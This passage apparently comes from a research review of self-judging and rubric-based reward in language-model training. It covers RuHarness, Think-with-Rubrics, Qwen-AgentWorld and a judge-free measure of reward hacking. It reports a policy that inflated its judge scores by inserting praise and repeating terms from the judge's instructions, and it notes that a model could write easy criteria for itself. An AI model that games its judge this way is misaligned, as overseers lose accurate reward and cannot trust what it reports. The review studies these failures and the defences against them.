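Li and Shi conclude that a same-model critic is a poor training reward in general, but their two tests don't rule out a use like the one in *AudioRSI*, where Fan and colleagues used their critic to choose between answers that a program had already marked. A critic can be too weak to replace an external reward and still be good enough to add to one. In the customer-service test, the external reward gave almost no signal, so the agent had to learn from the critic alone. On τ-bench, the outcome reward worked well by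 itself and the agent learned nothing from the critic's judgements. That is stronger evidence against the critic, but the appendix doesn't make clear whether the total reward in that run still included the outcome reward.

The 6% error rate doesn't explain the difference either. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly approved 28% of unmet checklist items and still raised IFEval by 10 points. The two rates measure different things, but the contrast suggests that where a judge makes errors matters more than how many it makes.

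The results are therefore compatible, though *AudioRSI* is weak evidence that self-judgement is worth using. Running its comparisons without the reward for correct answers would show how much the results depend on that reward. Li and Shi's critic is also worth testing on τ-bench, explicitly added to the outcome reward, which already worked there.

### Critics that fall behind

A judge can become outdated without growing lenient. Suppose an agent often buys an item without selecting a colour. At first, the question "Did it select the colour?" separates good attempts from bad ones. Once the agent always selects the colour, every attempt passes, so the question no longer distinguishes between them.

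*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this problem for agents whose weights never change. Their system, RuHarness, instead improves the software around the model, including prompts, tools and memory. The same model does the tasks, writes the criteria, judges the attempts and proposes the changes.

In each round, the model reviews its failures and turns recurring mistakes into criteria. For each attempt, it then marks every criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable, without seeing whether the attempt succeeded. A program compares these marks with the real outcomes. A criterion ranks highly if violations correlate with failure, if it covers many current failures and if it doesn't duplicate another criterion. Criteria become dormant when the failures they cover disappear, and can return if those failures recur.

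The system uses the ten best criteria to guide up to three proposed changes to the software. It keeps the best proposal only if that proposal raises the score on separate validation tasks by more than a set threshold, so a favorable self-assessment is not enough.

On held-out tasks in five areas, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 53.7% with RuHarness, 49.2% with the best competing method and 44.2% with the original software. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the figures were 38.0%, 32.7% and 24.5%. The competing methods differ from RuHarness in more than whether their criteria change, so these leads don't isolate the effect of updating the critic. Some of the leads are also small. The Qwen model's software-engineering scores are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests that RuHarness leads by two tasks there.

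A model that writes its own criteria could also choose easy ones. In Yu, Xu and colleagues' *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the model lists criteria before it answers, and a separately trained judge checks the answer against both that list and a reference list. To discourage short, trivial lists, the reward includes a bonus that is largest for ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen. The bonus depends only on the number of criteria, so ten trivial ones would still earn it in full. The reference list is a better safeguard because the model can't change it.

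### Praise addressed to the judge

A policy can still try to influence a separate judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained a model to predict how a computer environment would respond to an agent's action, such as what a terminal would print after a command. A language model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

The policy learned to raise its scores without making its predictions more accurate. It added praise to the predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. This praise is hard to spot because real software also prints success messages.

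The researchers responded with three changes. For tasks with a program that checks the prediction, they combined the judge's score with the program's at a ratio of nine to one. They also told the judge which parts of an output are predictable and must match the real output exactly, so praise in those parts earns no reward. Finally, they passed only the text between special tags to the judge, which hides any self-praise in the policy's reasoning.

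The tags alone would not have been enough, because the policy wrote its praise inside the prediction. The Tufa Labs experiment had the same weakness, since the misleading calculations were inside the answer tags. Exact matching deals with the praise directly, but it requires a real output to compare against. The paper doesn't report how much self-praise remained after these measures.

### A warning sign in the model's own probabilities

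Reward can rise while quality falls, so trainers need another way to tell when to stop. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that requires no judge, the self-internalization gap.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with an external model scoring each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. During training, the policy saw only the question. To compute the gap, the researchers put the rubric in the prompt and have the policy write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then measure how likely the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

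Δ = average of [log π(y | question) − log π(y | question, rubric)] per token

If the average log-probability is −0.8 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, Δ is −0.2. As the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it, Δ rises towards zero. If Δ stops rising, the policy is no longer learning the behaviour the rubric describes, even if its reward continues to grow.

The researchers compared Δ with the scores of three leading models not used in training. In two runs, the training judge was the relatively weak GPT-4o-mini, which increasingly credited the policy with meeting criteria it had not met. On medical questions, all three outside models rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% at the end. The training reward rose until the end of training or close to it, but Δ and the outside scores peaked partway through.

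In all four runs, Δ peaked within 100 training steps of the outside scores, and its correlation with them was between 0.91 and 0.97. The timing of the peaks is better evidence than the correlations, because any two measures that rise early in training will correlate. However, there were only four runs, and the researchers did not test the measure on a policy that judges itself. Such a policy's probabilities might be less informative if training also changed how it reads the rubric.

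The gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it can also improve while the answers get worse. In the medical run with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, Δ rose until the end. The three outside models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. In the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, about 90% of the weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.
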